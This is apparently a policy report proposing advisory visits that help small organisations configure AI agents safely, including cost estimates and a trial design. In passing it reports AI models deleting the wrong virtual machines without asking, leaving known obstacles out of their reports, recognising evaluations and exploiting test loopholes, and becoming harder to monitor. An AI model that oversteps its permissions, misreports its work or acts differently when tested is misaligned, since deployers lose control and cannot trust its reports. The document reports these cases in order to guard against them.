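*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) compared advice with something closer to enforcement among 1,688 home customers of an internet provider whose equipment attackers could use against others. The provider quarantined some customers, cutting off most of their internet access until they dealt with the problem or released themselves. It sent others only an email and did not contact a third group. About 87% of the quarantined customers fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who got an email. More than half of the third group also stopped being vulnerable, partly because such equipment often connects and disconnects by itself. The email may have done well because it came from a company the customers already dealt with.

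Workplace safety advice can be much closer to a counter-detailing visit. In the United States, a small employer can ask for a free, confidential consultation from a program that the federal safety regulator funds but keeps separate from its inspections. The consultant walks through the workplace and identifies hazards without issuing fines, and the employer agrees to correct the serious ones. An adviser on AI could review a firm's systems in the same way, looking at what each one can access and who checks its output. Confidentiality would matter here too, because a manager is unlikely to show an adviser a leak of customer data if the adviser might report it.

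Employers volunteer for consultations, so comparing their injury rates with other employers' has the same weakness as the evaluation of the Regional Extension Centers. The evidence for inspections is stronger because California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency hadn't chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and injury costs fell by 26%.

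An inspector points out hazards that the employer may not have noticed, but can also impose a fine and come back. The study measured the combined effect, so an unknown part of the 9.4% came from information alone. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign some workplaces to a consultation, some to an inspection and some to neither. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that a visit without penalties would probably reduce injuries by less than an inspection does.

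Safety inspectors also enforce specific rules, and employers have to record injuries. Most organizations that use AI have few specific rules to follow and don't count the harm their systems cause, so an AI adviser would usually have no threat of enforcement to back up the advice and no record of harm to consult.

### Agricultural extension

Agricultural extension, the model for both the Regional Extension Centers and the proposed "AI Extension", became a national system in 1914, when farmworkers made up 30% of the American workforce. *Cooperative Extension as a Transformative Intermediary in Rural Development*, by Torres Lugo and Pingel, describes a system that now covers more than 3,000 counties. Local agents, who usually live in the communities they serve, find out what people need and work with university staff to develop courses and advice. They can also take problems back to the researchers.

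Torres Lugo and Pingel think the extension system's main asset is the trust that agents build over many years. In a Missouri project that held meetings about training local workers, employers and other organizations took part more in regions where extension staff already knew them. The evidence comes from five small projects, which illustrate how agents work but don't measure whether people are better off. They also acknowledge that extension has fragmented funding and struggles to demonstrate its results, more than a century after it began.

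Jin and Huffman (2016) used data from 48 American states over several decades and estimated that public spending on agricultural extension earned a return of more than 100% a year. But states that spend more on extension may also have better universities, roads or farmers, which could explain part of that return. Jin and Huffman adjusted for some of these differences, but they could not randomly assign states to have more extension agents.

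Experiments in poorer countries have produced smaller estimates. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) combined studies in which farmers in sub-Saharan Africa and India received agricultural information by mobile phone. Yields rose by about 4%, and the odds that a farmer used the recommended fertilizers and other inputs rose by 22%. The messages cost so little to send that the gain was worth much more than the cost. A county agent who visits farms in person might do more, but at a much higher price.

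Extension would be harder for AI than for farming. Farmers in a county tend to grow similar crops in similar soil, so an agent who solves one farmer's problem has often solved the neighbors' too. A shop, a dentist and a law firm on the same street might each use a different AI product for different work. Advice on crops also lasts longer. A good planting date will probably still be good in five years, but a vendor can change an AI product's features and default settings overnight, and the adviser may not find out until a customer calls.

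## Which parts of the medical model carry over to AI deployers?

AI deployers differ from doctors in more than how quickly advice goes out of date. Where academic detailing succeeded in medicine, conditions were fairly favorable. The visitor brought evidence that researchers had largely settled to a doctor who made the same decision many times, and usually had a better option to offer. Pharmacy records showed whether prescribing changed, and insurers and governments gained when it did. Doctors also had a professional reason to listen. AI deployers meet some of these conditions better than others.

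### Settled evidence

A pharmacist who told a doctor that propoxyphene was only marginally effective could cite published trials. The drug's chemistry was the same inside a trial as outside it, and would be the same a year later. An AI counter-detailer would rely partly on evaluations, in which researchers set an AI system tasks and score the results. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing models before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

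Developers also control much of the evidence. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments use only public information, which rarely shows exactly how a developer ran a test or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Developers that give outsiders more access can influence when they do their assessments, what they cover and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest of four levels of assurance, where assessors still depend heavily on what the company tells them.

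Two developers have since given outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

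METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which suggests real independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR's readers have to take much of its evidence on trust, whereas a drug detailer can give a doctor the trial report.

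OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the program the company announced on November 16 is narrower. Transluce, one of the four outside organizations, will spend six weeks at OpenAI. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the visiting staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

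Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

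Even complete access would not tell the finance director whether to trust her payroll software. The OpenAI assessments begin with how models behave during training and inside the company. Apollo Research had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), because testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's own systems to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, this year. But a payroll supplier adds its own software, instructions and settings to a model, and assessors who work at the developer don't see those.

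The assessors' findings may also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks" as companies adjust models and the software around them. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold.

This condition therefore fails for claims about how reliable a particular product is, but it holds, with changes, for advice on how to set a product up. For example, an agent that can't open the salary file can't leak it, even if the underlying model changes. Nobody needs a trial to establish that, but only a study could show how many incidents such limits prevent.

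### One person who repeats the decision

A doctor who treats back pain makes much the same choice every week, usually alone, but several people share the decisions about an AI system. An AHRQ issue brief on AI in healthcare describes hospital leaders who choose the tools but may be unsure how to evaluate a vendor's claims. Clinicians may then receive a new tool with minimal explanation and have to work out for themselves how to use it responsibly.

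| Who | What they decide | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing committee | Which system to buy, and on what terms | Every few years |
| IT staff | What the system can access and which features are on | At installation and after major updates |
| Individual users | Whether to trust an answer | Many times a day |

Individual users are most like doctors in how often they decide, but a visitor might have to see hundreds of them to change one hospital. The committee makes the biggest decision, and AHRQ suggests, among other things, that it ask vendors for known failure modes and for accuracy in different patient groups. But the visit would have to come in the few months when the committee is choosing, and a member the visitor convinces may be outvoted by colleagues who liked the demonstration.

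IT staff are probably the best people to visit because they make similar decisions whenever the organization adds a tool, and one settings change applies to everyone who uses it. In a dental practice or a shop, the owner may do all three jobs, so the right person is easy to find but may not have 20 minutes to talk.

The results would also look different. A typical program changes the treatment of about one patient in 25, spread across many doctors. A firm either limits its agent's access to files or doesn't, so an effect of the same size would mean that the program led four more firms in every hundred to make the change. This condition holds with changes, mainly that the visitor has to find out who controls the agent's settings before making an appointment.

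### A clear better option

Doctors could replace propoxyphene with aspirin or acetaminophen. For AI, the replacement is often the same product with different settings, such as an agent that drafts payments but can't send them. The condition that a replacement be available therefore holds for AI, perhaps better than in medicine, because the firm keeps the product it has paid for.

The medical model fails when a firm wants to know which of two products is safer. The vendors that filled in the FactSheet reported no results on a shared public test, so a visitor would have little to compare. Sometimes the best advice is not to use AI for a task, and then the visitor can offer only the old way of doing it as an alternative.

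The standard advice to have a person check the output is incomplete. AHRQ compares clinicians who supervise AI with airline pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots changed the pilot's job from flying to monitoring. Pilots missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost manual skills, until research, redesign and training reduced these problems. Similarly, a payroll clerk who has approved 400 correct payslips in a row probably won't read the next one carefully. A better key message would be to check every payslip that differs from last month's by more than 10%.

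### Records that show change

Avorn and Soumerai could check Medicaid claims to see whether doctors had changed their prescribing, without having to ask them. Software also keeps records, and an administrator can usually look up which files an AI agent can open. But the firm and its vendor hold these records, their format varies by product, and no equivalent of Medicaid collects them, so a researcher would have to ask each firm for permission to see them.

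Records of harm are worse. AHRQ warns that hospitals' safety systems may not catch AI errors without adjustment, because the output can look plausible and still be clinically inappropriate. It advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event and to add AI categories to their incident reports. Hospitals have reported incidents for decades, so a shop with a chatbot is unlikely to track AI errors better than they do. The condition therefore fails for harm but holds, with changes, for settings, since an owner can show the visitor the settings page.

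### A payer who gains

Medicaid paid for the drugs, so it kept the savings when doctors prescribed fewer of them. The harm from AI mistakes is spread across many people. A firm bears some of it, but so does an applicant whom its hiring software wrongly rejects, and the applicant may never find out about the mistake.

Business insurers could be the closest equivalent. Brundage and colleagues refer to requests from insurers about excluding AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to settle these quickly, one way or the other. The outcome affects whether insurers have a reason to support visits, because an insurer gains when firms restrict their agents only if it has to pay for losses such as an agent deleting a client's files.

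European governments have a legal reason to help, because the Commission and the member states must support deployers' efforts on AI literacy. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, mentions training opportunities as one form of support. That could justify paying for visits, but the duty doesn't itself provide the money. Organizations with many sites, such as hospital chains and large school districts, could pay for visits to their own staff and keep the benefit, as the Veterans Health Administration does. Small firms currently have no comparable source of funding.

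### A reason to listen

Professional duty and concern for patients give doctors a reason to listen to a visitor. Deployers' reasons vary more. Lawyers must still protect client confidentiality when they use a chatbot. An employer that underpays its staff owes them the money whether a clerk or a program made the mistake. A shop owner with an online chatbot may feel no pressure to listen until a customer complains.

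The AI Act adds legal duties in Europe, although the July amendments postponed the most demanding ones. The dates below come from the amending regulation, the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

| Date | What applies to deployers |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Support for staff's AI literacy (weaker since July 2026); bans on certain uses |
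| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including a duty to disclose deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services |
| August 2, 2028 | The same duties for high-risk systems built into products that safety law already regulates |
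| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The literacy duty covers nearly every deployer, but it now requires little. The original Article 4 required organizations to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, while the amended version requires them to take measures that support literacy, without having to guarantee a specific level. According to the preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every organization and burdened smaller firms in particular.

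The duties that begin in December 2027 are much more concrete. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer could use help with each of these duties.

A firm can also take on heavier duties by accident. If it uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, the Act may treat the firm as the system's provider. The original provider then has to tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified, in terms of service that few shop owners will have read, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

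The transitional rules give firms a reason to buy early. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. AI products change so often that the exemption may not last, and the customer may not realize that an update has ended it.

The delay hasn't made it much clearer how to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments gained the EU time but changed little of substance. The European standards bodies have missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management for providers, and were still working on the rest. A visitor could explain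 the Act's dates to a confused employer but couldn't supply the missing standards.

Overall, the law gives professionals a reason to listen to safety information and, as 2027 approaches, does the same for European organizations with high-risk systems. The amended Act also lets the Commission's AI Office investigate and fine deployers of some systems. A small firm using a chatbot to write advertisements has very little legal reason to listen.

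### Do AI vendors persuade as drug companies do?

AI vendors use some of the same marketing methods as drug companies. Google's offer of three free months of office software resembles drug samples, AI companies pay for professionals' training, and vendors have used a disclosure form as an advertisement.

The case for counter-detailing also depends on the assumptions that sellers talk to deployers often and that these conversations change what deployers do. Larkin's estimate of drug representatives' influence came from prescription records and can't be used to estimate how much an account manager's demonstration changes a firm's settings. It is unclear whether AI vendors choose which small firms to approach as carefully as drug companies choose doctors.

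Software vendors can also switch a feature on in an update, a method drug companies lack. A drug company has to persuade a doctor before a patient gets a new pill, while the payroll supplier only had to mention its new features in a renewal pack. A vendor that hosts its own software can usually see who uses a feature without buying records from anyone. If vendors influence firms mainly through default settings, knowing what each product does by default would help an adviser more than practicing answers to sales arguments.

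European law gives a salesperson's claims some weight. Under the definitions that Eduverse reproduces, a system's intended purpose depends partly on promotional materials and statements. A provider that advertises its chatbot as good at choosing between job applicants may make it a high-risk system by doing so, so customers should keep copies of sales materials.

### The case against transfer

If a program for AI deployers prepared as thoroughly as the medical ones, the AI product it advised on might change before it reached its last firm, leaving its advice out of date.

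The best reply is to build visits around advice that doesn't depend on the model, such as restricting an agent's access or requiring approval before it sends money. But lasting advice tends to be general, and a firm may have heard it already, as the doctors in Lisbon had. One solution may be to point out specific problems, as the Heartbleed warnings did by listing machines that even people who knew about the flaw had missed. Similarly, most IT managers know that software shouldn't have more access than it needs, but may not know that the new assistant can read everyone's calendar. The objection is therefore strong against leaflets and lectures, but weaker against visits that examine the firm's own system.

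Deployers may also be too varied for any visitor to know enough, whereas the Harvard pharmacists had to learn about only three kinds of drug. The variety may be smaller than it looks, because most of the UK firms that Bharier and colleagues surveyed relied on widely available tools. A visitor who knew a few common products well and worked in one industry at a time could be useful to many firms. But such a program would miss the firms with tailored systems, and some of those firms may have the most to lose.

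The hardest objection to answer is that binding rules or safer products would do more. A vendor that ships its agent with file deletion turned off protects every customer who keeps that setting, while a visiting program of typical strength would persuade about four firms in a hundred. In medicine, the Harvard visits reduced prescribing of propoxyphene and the other target drugs, but the propoxyphene problem ended only in 2010, when its makers withdrew the drug from the American market at the regulator's request.

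It also took 27 years from the publication of the trial, and patients treated in the meantime benefited from better prescribing. AI rules are slow too. The EU delayed its duties on deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months before they applied. Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma behind such delays, which is that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A visiting program is easier to correct than a law, because it can drop a bad recommendation the following week. Deployers also need help complying with the rules. Article 26 requires trained people to oversee high-risk systems, and a small employer will need someone to explain what that oversight involves.

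These replies justify visits only as a supplement to rules and safer products. If a vendor can remove a risk by changing a default, governments and large customers should press for that before anyone pays for visits. Visitors' time is better spent on decisions that only the customer can make, such as which files to connect, who approves a payment and whether the task needs AI.

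## What would an AI safety visiting service do, and how could it be tested?

Nobody appears to run a service that visits organizations to give them independent advice on AI safety, so the one described here is hypothetical. Its parts come from the medical programs, the security warnings and the Regional Extension Centers, and nobody has tried them together.

Small medical practices are one group that might want such a visitor. Chauhan (2026), in *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)*, says they face the same legal exposure as large health systems but have no specialist staff to check software. Chauhan, a family doctor and former telehealth executive, cites a 2026 American Medical Association (AMA) survey in which 81% of physicians used AI professionally and 88% said validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted entity would make them comfortable adopting it.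 Chauhan writes that private practices have no such entity to help them.

Those physicians wanted someone to vouch for a product, which a visitor could rarely do. The survey therefore shows demand for a trusted outsider, but not necessarily for one who mainly advises changing the settings.

### Who would visit, and whom

A new service should probably start with one industry in one region and the two or three AI agents that firms there use most. Firms with 20 to 250 staff would suit a first program, because they have shared files worth protecting but often no security specialist.

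If an outside contractor controls the agent's settings, the contractor should join the conversation. Otherwise the manager may agree to a change and then have to persuade the contractor to make it.

The best time to visit is before the firm buys. Chauhan warns that after a customer signs the contract, its "commercial leverage is gone". A firm that has already signed can still change its settings, so the service needn't turn it away, but the firm is less likely to get new terms from the vendor.

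If the service waits for firms to call, it will mostly hear from careful ones. It could instead work from a list, as drug representatives do, perhaps supplied by a trade association willing to introduce the visitor. An introduction would help because some website operators mistook a university's security warnings for fraud, and a stranger who phones and asks to see a firm's file permissions would seem more suspicious.

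The visitor could be someone who has managed office software for small organizations and is good at talking to people. Like the Harvard pharmacists, this person would already know the subject and would only need to learn the chosen products, the evidence and how to run the conversation. The medical trials don't establish which profession makes the best visitor, so a service could hire people from several backgrounds and compare their results.

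A second person, the editor, would work at the office, reading developers' safety reports, testing the products and writing the key messages.

### Keeping the messages current

A key message has to contain an action that the customer can take and the visitor can check. For AI, the message also has to still apply after the next model release. OpenAI released or updated its models five times in less than eleven weeks in the fall of 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.

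| Date in 2026 | Release | What a deployer might need to know |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Fewer destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Later in September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Cheaper models that OpenAI trained in similar ways |
| October 7 | Updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna | New safety results |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | New safety results |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | More likely to leave obstacles out of their reports |

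The models' behavior improved in some ways and worsened in others from one release to the next. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. GPT-6 Astra improved on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the system card's finding that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting their work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

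In September, a visitor could have correctly told firms that the newest model was less likely to delete their files. By late November, the visitor would also have had to warn them about incomplete reports.

The editor could deal with this by giving every message an expiry date. Advice to let an agent open only the folders it needs could last a year, because it doesn't depend on how a model behaves. Advice about how a particular model reports its work should expire when the vendor changes the model.

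After each release, the editor would read the developer's safety report, repeat the service's own short tests on the products it covers, and decide whether to keep, reword or withdraw each message. OpenAI's average of one release every 19 days would mean about 19 reviews a year. If the service covered three developers releasing at that pace, the editor would have nearly 60 reviews a year, or about six weeks of work at half a day each. Firms already visited should get an email only when the advice to them changes, or they will soon stop reading the emails.

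Developers also revise published results. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) changed GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. The editor would therefore need to recheck old sources as well as read new ones.

The editor should also trust bad results more than good ones, especially when a developer publishes bad results about its own product. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

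### What the visitor leaves behind

The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) is a good starting point for the handout. The AMA wrote it with a group of 21 medical specialty societies and Manatt Health, a legal and consulting firm. It covers five topics and lists facts to establish, warning signs and follow-up questions for each. The warning signs include a vendor that gives no information on known failure modes. The guide also advises doctors to find out who is responsible for monitoring the tool, how the vendor will tell them about updates, and how they will review and approve them.

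The guide is too long for a handout, and the AMA wrote it for tools that support clinical decisions. It also lets doctors decide what level of risk suits their practice, whereas a key message has to include a recommendation. A visiting service could keep the guide's questions and reduce the rest to one sheet of paper.

The front would have the three key messages, with blank spaces for the folders the agent may open, the person who can switch it off and the date of the last check. The back would have the sources with their dates, a phone number, and three questions for the vendor, which Chauhan wants answered in the contract:

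- How much notice will we get before you change the model?
- What evidence will you send to show that it still performs as well?
- Can we stay on the old version while we check the new one?

Chauhan also thinks a practice should be able to cut off a tool's access within a few hours, without filing a support ticket. The visitor could ask the manager to try this during the visit. Managers who don't know how will learn more from trying to work it out than from the handout. Leaflets did little by themselves in the medical trials, so the handout is mainly useful as a reminder of what the firm agreed to.

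### Disclosing interests

Visitors would start by saying who employs them and who pays for the service. The service would accept no money, free licenses or referral fees from AI vendors, and its staff would own no shares in individual AI companies. It would publish its budget and every key message, including those it had withdrawn. Vendors could then report factual errors, and the service would publish its replies. This would give vendors less reason to complain, as the drug industry did, that nobody checks the visitors' evidence.

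Funding could bias the advice even if none of it comes from vendors. A service that raises money by worrying people about AI has a reason to exaggerate the risks, and one paid for each firm that adopts AI has a reason to play them down. Visitors should therefore earn the same whether or not the firm changes anything, and telling a firm that its settings are fine should count as a successful visit.

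Chauhan leads an institute on healthcare AI and has written a ten-volume series on the subject, so the article's warnings may bring in some business, but they are still sensible. The author's note mentions both the institute and the series, so readers can take them into account.

The visitor would also explain what happens to the information the firm provides. A manager who has just discovered that an agent could read everyone's salary will want to know whether the visitor will tell anyone. The service could promise to report only anonymous totals, much as workplace safety consultants keep their findings confidential.

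### A visit to a 60-person firm

In this example, a visitor brings real safety warnings to an imaginary property management company with 60 staff. In late November 2026 the company buys an AI agent that runs on GPT-6.2, to match contractors' invoices with work orders and tidy the shared drive. The person who installs it uses the operations manager's account, so the agent can open everything she can, including payroll, tenants' bank details and disciplinary records.

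The visitor asks what the agent does, then asks the manager to look up which folders it can open. The manager expected two or three, but the settings page shows that the agent can open all of them.

The first key message is to let the agent open only the folders its job requires, and to have it work on copies. The visitor cites the May guidance in which six agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, summarized in *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). CISA names privilege escalation, in which a program or intruder gains more access than it should have, as a risk.

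An example makes the message easier to remember. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a user who allowed the model to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. A property company's agent could make the same mistake with last year's invoices. If the agent can open only one folder, and that folder contains only copies, it can't damage the originals.

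The second message is to tell the agent to list everything it couldn't find or finish, and then to check the agent's count against the company's own. This comes from OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.2. OpenAI tested the added instructions in Codex, where they didn't remove the problem completely, and they may work less well in another vendor's invoice software.

The visitor therefore suggests a test in which the manager gives the agent a list of 20 invoices, hides one and asks it to process them all. If the agent reports that it has finished the whole batch, she will have seen the problem for herself. If it mentions the missing invoice, it might not do so next time, so the count is still a better safeguard than the instruction.

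The third message is to repeat both checks whenever the vendor changes the model, or once a month if the vendor doesn't announce changes. Chauhan warns that a tool a practice validated in October may have changed by the following June. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI made at least one release each month. The checks should take about ten minutes, and one named person should be responsible for them.

The manager doesn't see why she should restrict the agent. The salesperson told her that the new models are much safer than the old ones and that the agent asks before doing anything important.

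The visitor starts by agreeing that she has a point. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. OpenAI also advertises that Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome.

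The visitor then asks how often the "safer" model still misbehaves. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest rate in OpenAI's chart of misbehavior by GPT-5.6 was about a quarter of one percent of real coding tasks, or one in 400. At half that rate, one in 800, a company that gives its agent 40 tasks a day would average one case every 20 working days, or about one a month.

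This figure is very rough. OpenAI employees set the coding tasks, the two results may not count the same behavior, and many of the cases may have done no damage. But it helps the manager see that a model can improve a great deal and still be one she doesn't want in the payroll folder. GPT-6.2 is also newer than the model in the brochure, and its reports are more likely to leave out obstacles.

The manager's main worry is that staff will complain if the agent can't find things. The visitor suggests starting with the two folders needed for the invoice work and adding others when someone gives a reason. The manager changes the access while the visitor is there and agrees to try the missing invoice test by Friday. She won't promise monthly checks, because nobody has time. The visitor asks whether the office administrator could do the first one, and the manager says she will ask.

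The editor left some things out of the visit, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes Astra harder to monitor. That matters a great deal to OpenAI, but a property manager can do nothing about it.

The visitor returns in January, about six weeks after the first visit, because the second visit in the English trial came too soon. The access limits are still in place, except that someone let the agent into the staff folder to prepare a vacation schedule and forgot to remove its access afterward. In the test, the agent mentioned the missing invoice, so the manager stopped counting. The vendor has switched to a newer model, and its email about the change went to an inbox that nobody reads.

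The visitor and the administrator remove the extra access, repeat the two checks and have the vendor's notices sent to the administrator. The first visit couldn't have prevented most of these problems, because they came from using the agent. After the second visit the company can call with questions, but it gets no more visits unless it adopts another agent.

### What it would cost

Suppose $200,000 pays for one full-time visitor, a part-time editor, travel and software licenses for a year, and the visitor makes 400 visits that year. Each visit then costs $500. With two visits per organization, the service reaches 200 organizations at $1,000 each.

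These assumptions are optimistic. The visitor would have to make about two visits every working day, while Vermont's program delivered 183 sessions in a year. If the visitor managed only 200 visits on the same budget, every cost below would double.

Some of the 200 organizations would have adopted the safeguard anyway, and others won't adopt it at all. The useful figure is the cost of each additional organization that does:

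Cost per organization changed = cost per organization visited ÷ rise in the share that adopts the safeguard

| Rise in adoption | Organizations changed each year | Cost per organization changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 8 | $25,000 |
| 10 points | 20 | $10,000 |
| 15 points | 30 | About $6,700 |

Four points is the typical effect of academic detailing, and ten points is close to what the better security warnings achieved.

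Whether $10,000 is a good price depends on what the safeguard prevents. Suppose a mishap with an unrestricted agent would cost the firm and its customers $50,000. At $10,000 per organization changed, the visits pay for themselves only if the safeguard lowers the chance of a mishap by at least 20 percentage points over the time it stays in place. If the visits cost $25,000 per organization changed, the safeguard would have to lower the chance by 50 points, which is hard to believe. The service should therefore choose firms that could do a lot of damage, such as those with thousands of people's medical or financial records. It would also help if each visit led to more than one change.

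Letters might be more cost-effective than visits. If a mailing costs $10 per firm and raises adoption by one percentage point, $200,000 would reach 20,000 firms and change 200 of them, at $1,000 each. That is ten times as many as the same money would change through visits with a ten-point effect. But if letters have no effect, as in several medical trials, the whole $200,000 is wasted. Before paying for visits on a large scale, a funder needs to know whether the effect of letters is zero or one point, and a difference that small is very hard to measure.

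### Who could pay

| Payer | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Public grants | Can pay for advice that protects outsiders, such as job applicants | Governments can withdraw the money or tie it to adoption |
| Levy on vendors | Steady income that vendors don't control | Hard to decide who owes it |
| Legal settlements | The vendor has no further say | The money runs out |
| Insurers | Gain when claims fall, if their policies cover AI losses | Firms may hide problems from their insurer's adviser |
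| Member fees | Advice can fit one industry closely | Small firms may not pay enough |

Member fees are appealing because the people who get the advice also pay for it, but a small fee would fund few visits. If a trade association with 4,000 members charged each of them an extra $50 a year, it would raise $200,000, enough to visit 200 members a year, or each member about once every 20 years. Visiting everyone every two years would require a fee of $500 a year. Members might not pay that, since most of the doctors who had help from the Regional Extension Centers wouldn't or couldn't pay to continue it.

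Insurers have a better reason to pay, and some of them could offer lower premiums to firms that restrict their agents. But firms would have to admit their problems to the company that sets their premiums. An insurer could pay an independent service and agree to see only totals, but it would probably lose interest if it couldn't tell which of its customers had improved.

Deciding who owes a levy like Vermont's would be harder for AI than for drugs, because one AI product can involve a model developer, a software company and a reseller. A legislature could avoid this by charging only the largest developers. Fifty services of the size described here would cost $10 million a year, the same amount Google.org gave the Small Business Development Centers in 2024. Developers would still have a reason to lobby against the levy.

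Settlement money suits a trial better than a permanent service because both the money and the trial are temporary. A one-time public grant would also work. If the trial succeeded, a levy would probably be the safest permanent source, with a public body collecting it and a separate board choosing the topics. The Regional Extension Centers were paid for each customer who adopted the technology. The visiting service should instead receive a fixed sum, whoever funds it.

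### A trial

The trial would recruit organizations that already use an AI agent with access to their files, and randomly assign each to receive two visits, the same advice by mail, or nothing. The comparison with mail matters most, because visits would not be worth their extra cost if letters worked as well.

The trial should randomize whole organizations, because a settings change affects everyone who works there. Organizations that share an IT contractor should go into the same group, or the contractor may apply advice from one client's visit to a client assigned to receive no visit.

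The main outcome would be whether the agent can open files that it doesn't need. Three months after the first visit, and again after a year, an assessor who doesn't know which group the firm is in would ask to see the settings over a shared screen. The assessor would then put a harmless marked document in the payroll folder and ask the agent to summarize it. If the agent can, the firm hasn't adopted the safeguard, even if the manager believes it has. Unlike Vermont's surveys, this test wouldn't depend on participants' own reports.

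Assessors could also run the missing invoice test and ask when someone last rechecked the agent. The researchers should register both as secondary outcomes in advance. They should also record how much work the firm still gives the agent, since a firm could pass the main test by making its agent useless.

All the firms have to agree to a direct check before the trial starts, and a firm that knows someone will inspect its AI permissions may tighten them beforehand. The researchers could reduce this problem by asking for consent to a general review of the firm's software, with AI permissions as one item among many. If an assessor finds something dangerous, the firm should be told as soon as the assessor has recorded the result.

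The number of organizations depends on how small an effect the trial has to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when none exists, and want an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The number needed in each group is then approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of organizations that would have the safeguard without visits, p₂ is the share that would have it with visits, and 7.85 comes from the two conventions. If visits raise the share from 30% to 45%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 160 organizations. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect one-third the size takes almost nine times as many organizations.

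| Share with the safeguard | Organizations needed per group | Cost of visiting one group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 45% | About 160 | $160,000 |
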